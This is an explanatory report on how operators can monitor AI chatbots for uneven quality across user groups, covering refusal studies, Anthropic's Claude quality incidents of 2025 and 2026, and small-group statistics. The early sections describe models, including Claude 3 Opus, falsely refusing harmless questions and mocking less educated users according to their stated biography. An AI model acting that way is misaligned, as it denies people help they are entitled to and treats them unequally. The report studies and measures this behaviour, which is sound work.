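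A monitor that tracked education alone could easily miss Claude's higher refusal rate for less educated foreign users. If foreign users made up a tenth of an operator's less educated users, Claude's refusal rate for all less educated users would be 0.9 × 3.01% + 0.1 × 10.9%, or 3.8%, barely above the rate with no biography. The operator has to track combinations of traits, which makes the groups even smaller.

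Many of the refusals were clearly false, because Claude answered the same questions correctly for other users. When given no biography, it correctly chose nuclear bombs as the type that releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat. It told a less educated Russian user that it would rather not discuss weapons and suggested fishing or folk music instead. It also refused some questions about anatomy, drugs, Judaism and the September 11 attacks for less educated users from Iran or Russia. Operators can easily test for false refusals by making the same comparison. If a model answers a question correctly under one biography but refuses it under another that gives no cause for suspicion, the operator can count the refusal as false without debating whether the question was harmless.

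Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users and for the other two models. If the same share applies to less educated foreigners, they received such a refusal on nearly one question in twenty.

Many studies detect refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", because reading every answer is slow. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, checked such a filter by hand on 504 answers from Google's Gemma 3. The filter flagged no answer wrongly and caught 98.5% of the refusals. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals in their full data were explicit policy blocks, so a monitor that counted only those would have missed nearly all the refusals. In the rest, the model evaded the task, for instance by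 asking for "the full prompt". The prompts were unfinished sentences, so some of these evasions may have been genuine confusion, though the user still got no help.

Using a list of phrases to detect refusals is riskier in ongoing monitoring than in a single study. Haq and Saldías built their list from a sample of answers, so if an update led the model to decline in different words, the measured refusal rate would fall even if the model refused just as often. People monitoring a model therefore need to recheck the list after every update, using answers from each group.

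### Later models

*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on six models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Some of the biographies had nothing to do with the question. For example, an aspiring shipbroker might ask where a German scientist studied medicine. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, an unrelated biography lowered the accuracy of the older Claude 3 Sonnet from 87.6% to 60.0%, but that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet only from 92.8% to 92.3%. The newer models still became less accurate on biomedical questions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet falling from 53.2% to 44.1% and Llama 4 from 49.4% to 45.1%.

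The researchers then examined 2,000 cases in which the biography had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, a model claimed not to know something. In others, it responded to the biography instead of the question. One model refused to tell a user described as a safecracker which country calls its parliament the Vouli, saying it could not help with illegal activities.

Newer models' answers seem to depend less on the user's biography, but this is a loose generalisation from a few model families, and every model named so far is old by the standards of late 2026. An operator can't infer from these results how its current model behaves. The method is easy to repeat, though, and monitoring requires repeating it anyway.

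### Names in real conversations

Exam questions are a small part of what people ask chatbots. For their study of names, Eloundou and colleagues took 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT's paying users had written up to January 2024. They used only the first message of each conversation, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next. They then replayed each message under names typical of different genders and races. This imitates a real feature of the product, since ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time, mostly through its memory of earlier chats.

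GPT-4o graded answers from GPT-4o mini on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity. There was no statistically significant difference in the grades by the user's gender or race.

The grader also compared pairs of answers for harmful stereotypes. Here chance is a problem. One user asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the model picks each meaning half the time, whatever the name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype, and in another quarter they will get the reverse. The study therefore measured

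net stereotype rate = share of stereotyped pairs − share of reversed pairs,

which is zero in this example. The net rate for gender was below 0.1% on random chats for every model tested. On requests to write a story, it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, and was below 1% for the others. An average over all chats would have hidden that difference, so a monitor needs results by task as well as by group.

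When the researchers told the grader which answer had gone to which group, it rated almost any difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the group labels. They fixed this by hiding the labels and having the grader guess which answer would stereotypically go to which group.

They then asked paid raters to judge some of the same pairs, using public prompts to protect users' privacy. The correlation between the grader's scores and the raters' average was 0.86 for gender. In comparisons with White names, it was 0.75 for Asian, 0.67 for Black and 0.34 for Hispanic names. A grader this uneven could miss a problem among Hispanic users that it would catch between men and women. Graders from other companies were not substantially better overall. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study of personalised research assistants, four model judges predicted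 real users' satisfaction no better than always guessing the more common answer. People therefore have to check a sample of grades from every group, and they can use that sample to correct the rest.

### From a single test to a monitor

To turn such a test into a monitor, an operator fixes a set of questions and writes several biographies for each user group. The operator puts every question to the model under every biography, stores the answers, and repeats the process after each update. As with the fixed test sets in medicine, any change in the results must then come from the system or from chance.

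The operator also no longer depends on user traffic, so a group with 2% of the conversations can have as many test answers as the largest group. With 500 questions and 20 biographies, each version has to produce 10,000 answers, and an automated check can score most of them if the questions have known answers.

The comparison works question by question. Let y be 1 if the model refuses a question and 0 if it doesn't. For question i and groups g and h, the change in the gap is

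D(i) = [y(i, g, new) − y(i, h, new)] − [y(i, g, old) − y(i, h, old)],

and the average of D over all questions is the change in the gap for the whole set. Here are invented results for 500 harmless questions and one biography from each group:

| Biography | Refused by both versions | Only by the old | Only by the new | By neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group g | 15 | 5 | 25 | 455 |
| Group h | 15 | 5 | 7 | 473 |

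Refusals rise from 20 to 40 (4% to 8%) for group g and from 20 to 22 (4% to 4.4%) for group h. The gap between the groups widens by 18 questions, or 3.6 percentage points.

For group g alone, only the 30 questions whose result changed are informative about the update. If the update had not affected how often the model refuses, each of these would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, and the chance of 25 or more becoming refusals would be about 0.016%. This is McNemar's test, which Akpinar and colleagues used. An ordinary comparison of 20 in 500 with 40 in 500 treats the two sets of answers as unrelated and gives a probability of about 0.4%, which is still convincing but much weaker evidence. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used chi-square tests, which also treat paired answers as unrelated.

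The saving is larger for the change in the gap. Suppose four questions became refusals for both biographies, two stopped being refusals for both, and the other changes fell on different questions. Then D is +1 for 24 questions, −1 for 6 and 0 for the remaining 470. The standard error of its average is

√[(30/500 − 0.036²)/500] ≈ 1.08 points.

Four unrelated samples of 500 with the same refusal rates would give a standard error of 1.96 points. Pairing reduces the standard error here by as much as more than tripling the number of questions would, and it helps most with the quantity that is hardest to estimate from live conversations.

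The benefit of pairing depends on how consistently the model refuses the same questions. If refusals were random, pairing would have almost no benefit. An operator can measure this consistency by running the old model twice on the same questions and counting how many answers change. Repeated runs average out some of the randomness, but four runs of 500 questions are not equivalent to one run of 2,000 different questions, because they cover no new subjects.

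Asking more questions also can't make up for having too few biographies. In the experiment with paired biographies, Llama scored 67% on SciQ for a more educated American. With biographies adapted from those of real PhD students, it scored 89% for an American man and 90% for an American woman. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report no systematic difference between human-written and generated biographies, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of more than 20 points between descriptions of such similar people.

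If the change in the gap varies between biographies of the same group with a standard deviation of s, an average over B biographies has a standard error of at least s/√B, however many questions are asked with each one. If s is 3 points, the standard error is at least 3 points with one biography and at least 1 point with nine. An operator would therefore do better to use the next thousand answers to test new biographies than to measure the change for Alexei's biography more precisely.

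### How invented users can mislead

The researchers asked GPT-4 to write Alexei's biography, specifying someone "very uneducated" who "speaks poor English", and they acknowledge that language models tend to exaggerate and caricature the people they simulate. Some of the mockery may be role-play. In one example from the paper's extended version, Claude answered a question about inflation with "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." Claude seems to have been speaking as Alexei, not to him. Akpinar and colleagues saw models adopt the user's identity in 35 of their 2,000 cases. Role-play leaves the user no better off than mockery would, but the developer has a different fault to fix.

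*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared simulated users with real ones by having 800 people paste the same prompts into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. On requests for recommendations, such as films or companies, invented profiles tended to produce more varied answers than the real accounts did. On two medical exam questions, though, real accounts produced a wider spread of answers than any simulation did. So simulated users may overstate differences on some tasks and understate them on others.

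A constant exaggeration of the gap would distort a monitor's results less than a single audit's, since much of it cancels when the operator subtracts the old gap from the new one. An update that changes how the model treats biographies is a bigger problem. If a developer trained a model to ignore what users say about themselves, the gap in the test would close, but the model might still treat a user who writes poor English and never mentions his schooling as badly as before.

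Haq and Saldías found that stated identity and writing style can have different effects. Gemma 3's estimated refusal rate was 7.5 points higher when the user's description said he was Black than when it said he was White. When they left out the description and phrased the instruction in African American English, the rate differed from that for standard English by only 0.6 points. They represented the dialect with a single line of synthetic text, so the results might differ for real speakers. Still, an operator should test both kinds of signal and record the results separately.

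Multiple-choice questions also test only one part of honesty. They end after one short answer, so they can't show whether a model that picks the right option would then invent a source when asked to explain it, or give in when the user objects. It is also unclear how to score a model that says it is unsure. Claude told some less educated users that it did not want to guess and possibly mislead them, which sounds honest, but it had answered the same questions correctly for other users.

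The choice of questions can matter more than their number. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B with 30 requests for career advice under eight identities that combined age, gender and immigrant status. Neither model refused any request. This is weak evidence, because no refusals in 30 questions is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 10%, and the same version of GPT-4 had also hardly ever refused Poole-Dayan and colleagues' questions. The answers did differ in tone, which a monitor that counted only refusals would have missed. GPT-4 hedged its advice significantly more for younger men, using more words such as "might" and "could".

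Claude 3 Opus's refusals clustered on subjects such as weapons and reproductive anatomy, so a set of career questions might have missed them. A fixed set also goes out of date as people find new uses for a chatbot. The operator can regularly replace some of the questions with ones from each group's recent conversations, as privacy allows. It then has to test the old model on the new questions too, so it must keep that model available after the update.

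Finally, test messages have to reach the model by the same route as real users' messages. Akpinar and colleagues found that adding one instruction for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be an objective question-answering assistant cut the effect of an unrelated biography on its accuracy from 22% to 0.3% on one set of factual questions. Removing such an instruction from a product could suddenly create a gap between user groups, even if the model didn't change. In the OpenAI study, stereotype rates were roughly twice as high when ChatGPT got the name from its memory as when it got the name from a user-entered profile, which came with an instruction that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests.

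Outside researchers can rarely reproduce all this. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), on chatbots that answer health questions, reports that researchers can't tell whether a product uses location, past conversations or subscription tier, and can't always reset a session to a clean state. The operator can control each of these, so it is much better placed to run the test on the product each group actually uses.

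## Claude's quality losses of 2025 and 2026, which hit some users and not others

Anthropic has twice published a detailed account of how Claude got worse for some users. It said the models themselves were sound both times, and traced the problems to the servers that run them and the software around them. The effect on users therefore depended on which product they used, how they accessed it and how long they left a conversation idle.

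### Three server faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic sells access to Claude directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It runs the models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in this system.

The routing fault began on 5 August, when the system started sending some ordinary, shorter Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic had prepared for a coming version that could take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how the system distributed traffic raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so if a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up messages usually went there too.

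According to Anthropic, about 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Randomly misrouting just 0.8% of messages would produce the same figure among people who sent 44 messages each (1 − 0.992⁴⁴ ≈ 30%). The 30% therefore probably includes many people who got a single poor answer, and it doesn't show how many got poor answers all day.

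Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so a company using Claude through Vertex AI would hardly ever have encountered the fault.

The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August and affected only Anthropic's own platform. In one, a wrong setting on the Google chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. This fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

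The remaining fault affected how Claude picks its next token, which it draws at random from the most likely candidates. Anthropic found those candidates with a fast approximate method that was meant to err only among the least likely ones. A bug in the compiler, the software that turns the model's code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the method drop the most likely token instead. A patch from December 2024 hid the bug until Anthropic removed the patch. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

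The repairs also reached users at different times. Anthropic undid the token-selection change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, but for Opus 3 only on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints about Opus 3 matched the same bug. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident report on its status page, described the routing fault as resolved on 9 September, but the fix did not fully reach Bedrock until 18 September. An operator should therefore check every affected group again after a repair.

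### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For instance, it may write a syntax error, then correct it when the program won't run. A test that scores only the finished program would record a success.

The averages also moved very little. Suppose 4% of answers normally fail, and 10% fail when a request goes to the wrong server. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would then raise the overall failure rate by about 0.05 percentage points, and misrouting 16% would raise it by only about one point. At the initial rate of 0.8%, a 500-question test sent through the normal system would have had about four questions misrouted, and a test run on separate servers would have had none.

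Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the engineers down. The rules limit their access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so they often could not examine the failures they needed to reproduce. This probably makes diagnosis hardest for groups that seldom send feedback, even when monitoring detects a problem.

Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to the traffic change made that day.

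### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next episode affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Cowork, an Anthropic product for office tasks. Customers who sent requests directly to the models through the API, the interface for programmers, were unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces the decline to three changes:

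| Change | In force | Models | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who kept the default |
| Earlier reasoning discarded | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | People whose sessions carried the new instruction |

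Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At high effort, Claude Code sometimes thought for so long that it seemed to have frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The tests had therefore detected this loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much quality its users would give up for speed.

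Claude Code users could switch back from the new default, though most kept it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported for Fortune that Pro subscribers could not change it in Cowork or the desktop version of Claude.

A programming error caused Claude's reasoning to be discarded. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that it has a record of why it made a particular edit. Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once, when a user came back after an hour or more, to make resuming cheaper and faster. But the software deleted it on every later turn as well, keeping only the latest block. Claude continued working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug did not affect users who worked without a long break.

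Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's staff. One of them, a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

The length limit was an instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. It passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

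A drop that small is easy to miss. If it meant a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks solved, an unpaired comparison would need about 2,300 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The largest drop among several evaluations also tends to overstate the true change, but this one appeared in two models, so chance is a less likely explanation.

Anthropic says the reports were at first hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and that neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. Each change affected different traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline.

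Outside measurements did little to settle the matter. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 47% drop in Claude's code quality measured by the security firm TrustedSec. Another security firm, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. The firms measured different things, and Veracode's comparison of models is weak evidence about what happened inside Claude Code in March.

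### Repeated failures for the same user

Sticky routing and the reasoning bug both made failures repeat for the same person. The usual standard error assumes that every checked conversation is independent of the others. Ten conversations from someone stuck on a faulty server contain much less information than ten conversations from ten people. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

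design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of checked conversations from each user, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations from the same user. ρ is 0 when outcomes from the same user are no more alike than outcomes from different users, and 1 when all of a user's conversations have the same outcome. Dividing the total number of checked conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent conversations that would give an equally precise estimate.

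Suppose a fault leaves 5% of users on bad servers, where 44% of their conversations go wrong, while the rate for everyone else is 4%. The overall rate is 0.05 × 44% + 0.95 × 4%, or 6%. In this case ρ is the variance between users divided by the total variance:

ρ = 0.05 × 0.95 × (0.44 − 0.04)² / (0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 0.135

An operator checks 400 conversations, ten from each of 40 users. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.135, or about 2.2, so the 400 conversations give about as much information as 180 independent ones. The standard error rises from 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points.

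Clustering also occurs when nothing has broken, since a security engineer may keep asking the kind of question that the model refuses. With the same design effect, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate would have a rate of about 13% if the operator ignored the clustering.

Checking more conversations from the same 40 people has little benefit. However many the operator reads, the effective sample can't exceed 40/0.135, or about 300. One conversation from each of 400 users would give an effective sample of 400. If a few heavy users supply most of the conversations, the effective sample is smaller than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that everyone contributes equally.

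Clustering can also help an operator find a fault. If 1,000 users each had ten conversations and 6% of all conversations went wrong at random, about two users would have four or more failures. In the example with bad servers, about 36 would. A monitor should therefore also count users with repeated failures. This requires an identifier that links each person's conversations, but it need not reveal who the person is.

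The same reasoning applies to the best-known outside analysis of the 2026 decline, by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, she examined 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from reading files first to editing them straight away. If those sessions all came from one team, they are much stronger evidence about that team's experience than about other users'. She also dated the start of the shift to late February, before the first change that Anthropic identified. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had hidden some of Claude's reasoning without reducing it.

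### Complaints as a signal

In both episodes, complaints led Anthropic to faults that its tests had missed. But complaints are a poor guide to which users are most affected, because people complain only if they notice a problem, know where to report it and think reporting it is worth the effort.

The backlash in 2026 came largely from developers and heavy users. They send more messages, so they have more chances to encounter a fault, and they can recognise bad code. TrustedSec's chief executive warned that novices would not catch the flaws. Automated workflows may have nobody watching, and a Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that quality drops there go unnoticed until several tasks later.

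If a fault gives bad answers to 1,000 developers and 1,000 students, and 5% of the developers but only 0.5% of the students report it, the operator receives 50 complaints from developers and 5 from students, although the fault hit both groups equally.

Comparing a group's complaints with its own earlier complaints removes this bias only if its members remain equally likely to complain, and publicity can easily change that. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, reports that Claude Code users filed 35 complaints of unwarranted refusals in April 2026, more than in any earlier month on record. Opus 4.7 came out that month and may well have refused more, but Claude was also gaining users quickly and its problems were in the news. The 35 complaints can't be converted into a false refusal rate without knowing how many people used the product and whether the refusals were really unwarranted.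 A rise like this is a good reason to check a random sample of conversations, including some from groups that have not complained.

### What the logs should record

Each fault would have been easier to find if the operator could sort failures by the right technical detail:

| Fault | Details to record |
|---|---|
| Misrouting | Platform and server group |
| Stray characters | Chip type and configuration version |
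| Dropped tokens | Chip type and version of the token-selection code |
| Lower effort | Product and effort setting |
| Discarded reasoning | Product version and longest idle time |
| Length limit | Model version and system prompt version |

Comparing server groups directly can take far fewer checked conversations than looking for a change in the overall rate. In the earlier misrouting example, detecting the overall rise of 0.05 percentage points with 80% power would take about a million conversations, even if the operator knew the old rate exactly. Comparing the two server groups, with rates of 4% and 10%, would take about 220 from each.

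The log also has to record the quantity that changes. In July 2026, LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to models from different providers, had a caching fault that affected Claude Code sessions sent through Bedrock. The fault showed only in the number of tokens read from the cache, which neither LiteLLM's tests nor its monitoring measured.

Neither Claude episode is evidence of a demographic disparity. Anthropic published no results by language, sex, education or any similar trait, and none of the faults depended directly on one. But a technical fault can still affect one demographic group more than another if more of that group reaches Claude by the faulty route. For example, if the failure rate is 10% on one route and 4% everywhere else, a country where half the users take that route has an overall rate of 7%, and a country where a tenth do has a rate of 4.6%. An operator needs to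 record both country and route, because country alone would show the gap without explaining it, and route alone would reveal the fault without showing that it affected one country more.

### The remedies and what happened afterwards

After the 2025 episode, Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, and to develop better debugging tools that preserve privacy. It added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate token selection with an exact method. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a reader, Mike Hearn, who objected that Anthropic seemed to lack ordinary unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically, and was simply planning more evaluations.

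Less than six months later, Claude Code got worse, and the evaluations again failed to reproduce the problem at first. The 2025 faults had lasted about 30, 8 and 10 days before Anthropic deployed a first fix, and the 2026 changes lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. These durations show no obvious improvement, though six cases are too few to establish a trend. However, Anthropic says that in 2026 it could immediately confirm that its API and the systems running the models were unaffected. The new checks may have worked on the servers without protecting the product software.

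In April 2026 Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change. It also said it would test any change that might reduce intelligence for a trial period and release it gradually. It is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. In a retrospective test with that extra context, Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug and Opus 4.6 did not, though the test covered only one known bug.

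A gradual release could help detect uneven degradation, because users still on the old version can be compared with those on the new one. But if a user group supplies 2% of traffic and the new version goes to a random tenth of users, evidence of how the change affects that group will come from only 0.2% of conversations.

There is little evidence on whether the 2026 remedies worked. InfoQ reports that one Reddit user still found the length instructions in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. Maier describes new complaints within a week of Opus 5's release in July 2026, including that the model rewrote large sections of code to fix small bugs. Those complaints may be about how the new model normally behaves rather than a fault that better checks would have caught.

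## Shrinkage estimates for very small groups of school pupils

An operator that logs the country and route of every conversation can split its users into hundreds of groups, most with only a handful of checked conversations. American education officials have the same problem. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of pupils and publishes average scores by state and race, but only for groups with at least 62 pupils in the sample. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) reports that in some years this rule left American Indian and Alaska Native pupils out of the results in more than 40 states.

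If every group's raw average were published, small groups would again often look extreme by chance. After a newspaper named the English hospital trust with the highest death rate, *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* (Tu and Gilthorpe, 2007) re-examined the figures for 152 trusts and found that they varied more among small trusts, as chance would produce.

Small-area estimation combines a small group's own data with data from related groups. Most methods use some form of hierarchical shrinkage.

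### Where the weight comes from

Suppose that officials want to know what share of each group's pupils score below a basic level. A hierarchical model assumes that each group's true rate p comes from a distribution common to all groups, and that each pupil in the group then has probability p of scoring below the basic level. The beta distribution is a convenient choice for the common distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, and its density is proportional to

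p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1).

If x of the group's n tested pupils score below the basic level, the probability of that result is proportional to p^x × (1−p)^(n−x). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which gives

p^(a+x−1) × (1−p)^(b+n−x−1).

This is another beta distribution, with parameters a + x and b + n − x, and its mean is (a + x)/(a + b + n). Writing k for a + b and m for the overall mean a/(a + b) turns this into a weighted average:

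estimate = [n/(n + k)] × (x/n) + [k/(n + k)] × m

The group's own rate gets the weight n/(n + k), and the overall mean gets the rest. The effect is the same as adding k imaginary pupils with an average failure rate to every group. With m = 30% and k = 20, the estimates look like this:

| Pupils tested | Below the basic level | Raw rate | Weight on the group's own data | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
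| 2 | 2 | 100% | 9% | 36% |
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 50% | 45% |
| 60 | 36 | 60% | 75% | 53% |
| 500 | 300 | 60% | 96% | 59% |

The estimate for the group of two pupils is almost the same as the average of the other groups. Its standard deviation, which measures the remaining uncertainty, is 10 percentage points, the same as before anyone in the group took the test.

The value of k depends on the between-group variance τ², which measures how far the groups' true rates differ from one another. For a beta distribution τ² = m(1−m)/(k + 1), so

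k = m(1−m)/τ² − 1.

In the table, the true rates have a standard deviation τ of 10 points, which gives k = 0.21/0.01 − 1 = 20. If τ were 5 points, k would be 83 and the estimate for the group of 60 would fall to 43%. If τ were 20 points, k would be about 4 and the estimate would be 58%. The same 60 test results can therefore lead to quite different conclusions, depending on how much the other groups vary.

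Nobody observes τ directly, but the groups' results contain information about it. Raw rates vary because the true rates differ and because samples are noisy, so one can estimate τ² by subtracting the noise. If 20 groups of 40 pupils have raw rates with a standard deviation of 12.2 points, and sampling alone would produce 7.1, then τ is about √(12.2² − 7.1²), or 10 points. For groups of unequal size, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, derive

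τ² = [Σ n(g) × (z(g) − z̄)² − (G − 1)σ²] / [N − Σ n(g)²/N],

where z(g) is the raw rate of group g, z̄ the average over all pupils, G the number of groups, N the total number of pupils and σ² the variance of a single pupil's result.

The estimate of τ² is noisy. In the example with 20 groups, moving the observed variance up or down by one standard error varies k from about 13 to about 40. With only five groups, the same range includes τ² = 0, where k is infinite and every group gets the overall mean. A method that plugs in a single estimate of τ² (empirical Bayes) might then report that all groups are identical. A fully Bayesian model averages over the plausible values of τ², which generally gives intervals that better reflect the uncertainty.

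### Pupils in similar and unusual states

NAEP restricts access to its pupil-level data, so Yavuz and Kaplan built an artificial population of eighth-graders that matched published mathematics results. Scores ran from 0 to 500 with a standard deviation of 40. They selected the ten states most like the rest of the country, including Illinois and Arizona, and the ten least like it, including Alaska and Wisconsin. From each set they drew 100 samples, with up to 30 schools per state and 30 pupils per school, and estimated average scores for state-by-race groups that fell below the 62-pupil threshold. Some of these groups had about two pupils in a typical sample.

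They compared two hierarchical models that predict a pupil's score from characteristics such as race. The standard one lets each state have its own overall level but assumes that the effect of every characteristic is the same everywhere:

score = state level + common effects × characteristics + noise

The new, flexible model gives every state its own effects. The effect of characteristic j in a state comes from a normal distribution with mean μ(j) and between-state variance τ²(j), so the model can pool an effect more heavily when it is similar across states.

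This table gives the average error in points, by the number of pupils in the group:

| Pupils in the group | Similar states, standard model | Similar states, flexible model | Unusual states, standard model | Unusual states, flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 6.8 | 19.3 | 8.5 | 22.3 |
| Over 3, up to 10 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| Over 10, up to 30 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| Over 30 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

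The models rank very differently on coverage, the share of 95% intervals that contain the true value. The flexible model's intervals had 93% coverage in both sets of states, while the standard model's had 72% in the similar states and 50% in the unusual ones. For Asian pupils in Alaska, with about 26 in each sample, the standard model was off by 18.6 points on average, and its intervals contained the true score only 2% of the time. The flexible model was off by 6.8 points on average, with 95% coverage.

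In the paper's tables for the smallest groups, the standard model, which pooled more heavily, had lower coverage and smaller errors than the flexible model. Among Pacific Islander pupils in Nebraska, for example, it had 78% coverage and an average error of 9.9 points, compared with 87% and 30.2 points for the flexible model. These results contradict the paper's discussion of such groups, which says that heavy regularisation improved coverage but increased error where a group differed from those it borrowed information from. Heavy pooling did increase error in the unusual states, but in groups of more than ten pupils.

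In the tiniest groups, the flexible model's errors are about as large as those from averaging two pupils' scores and ignoring everyone else, which would give a standard error of 40/√2, or 28 points, and an average error of about 23. Yavuz and Kaplan also report that the model was no more precise overall than direct estimates. Its coverage was good because its intervals were wide, and although they reflect the real uncertainty, they are of little use to officials assessing a group of two. The standard model's small errors in these groups are not strong evidence in its favour either, because the simulation placed the groups' true averages close to the national ones. The standard model would probably miss a tiny group that really was different.

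The second half of the study used real results from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, with 571,251 pupils in 78 countries. Yavuz and Kaplan divided each country's pupils into natives and first- and second-generation immigrants, which made 234 groups. For groups of 30 or fewer pupils, the average interval was 109 points wide for direct estimates, 79 for the flexible model and 6 for the standard model. The flexible model's intervals overlapped the direct ones in 97% of these groups, and the standard model's did in 34%. Overlap is an easy test for wide intervals, though, because intervals of 109 and 79 points overlap whenever their centres are within 94 points of each other.

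In the flexible model, the estimated effect of family background varied little between countries, with a standard deviation of 9 points, while the immigration effects had standard deviations of 29 to 39 points. The standard model used the same immigration effect for every country, although first-generation pupils scored 96 points above natives in the United Arab Emirates and far below them in other countries. When Yavuz and Kaplan let the effects vary in an ordinary hierarchical model, the results were nearly identical to the flexible model's. The improvement therefore came from letting the effects vary. Their special prior for the variances hardly mattered with 78 countries, but it would matter more with 10 or 20 groups.

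### AI models and intersecting groups

Herlihy and colleagues tested shrinkage for evaluating AI models. They trained a model to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days, then treated another 73,988 admissions as the whole population so they knew the true answers. They repeatedly drew evaluation sets of 5,000 from these admissions and divided each set into 32 groups by race, age and sex. In one set, nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80.

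Their method, structured regression, predicts a group's result from its race, age and sex separately, from averages such as the number of earlier hospital visits, and from an adjustment for that particular combination. It chooses the coefficients θ that minimise

Σ (predicted result − observed result)² / σ²(g) + λ × Σ|θ|,

where σ²(g) is the sampling variance for group g. The second term penalises large coefficients, so an adjustment for one combination survives only if it improves the fit enough. With λ = 0 the method returns the raw results, and with a very large λ it gives every group the same figure. Cross-validation, which tests each candidate λ on data held out from the fit, picks a value in between.

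Structured regression and two simpler shrinkage methods were much more accurate than separate estimates for each group on six measures, including accuracy and false positive rate, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to be best for small groups, while empirical Bayes was slightly better for large ones. The three methods differed little, so an operator could reasonably start with the simple formula. However, structured regression has an established way to calculate intervals. These intervals had close to the intended coverage and were up to 20% narrower than those from separate estimates.

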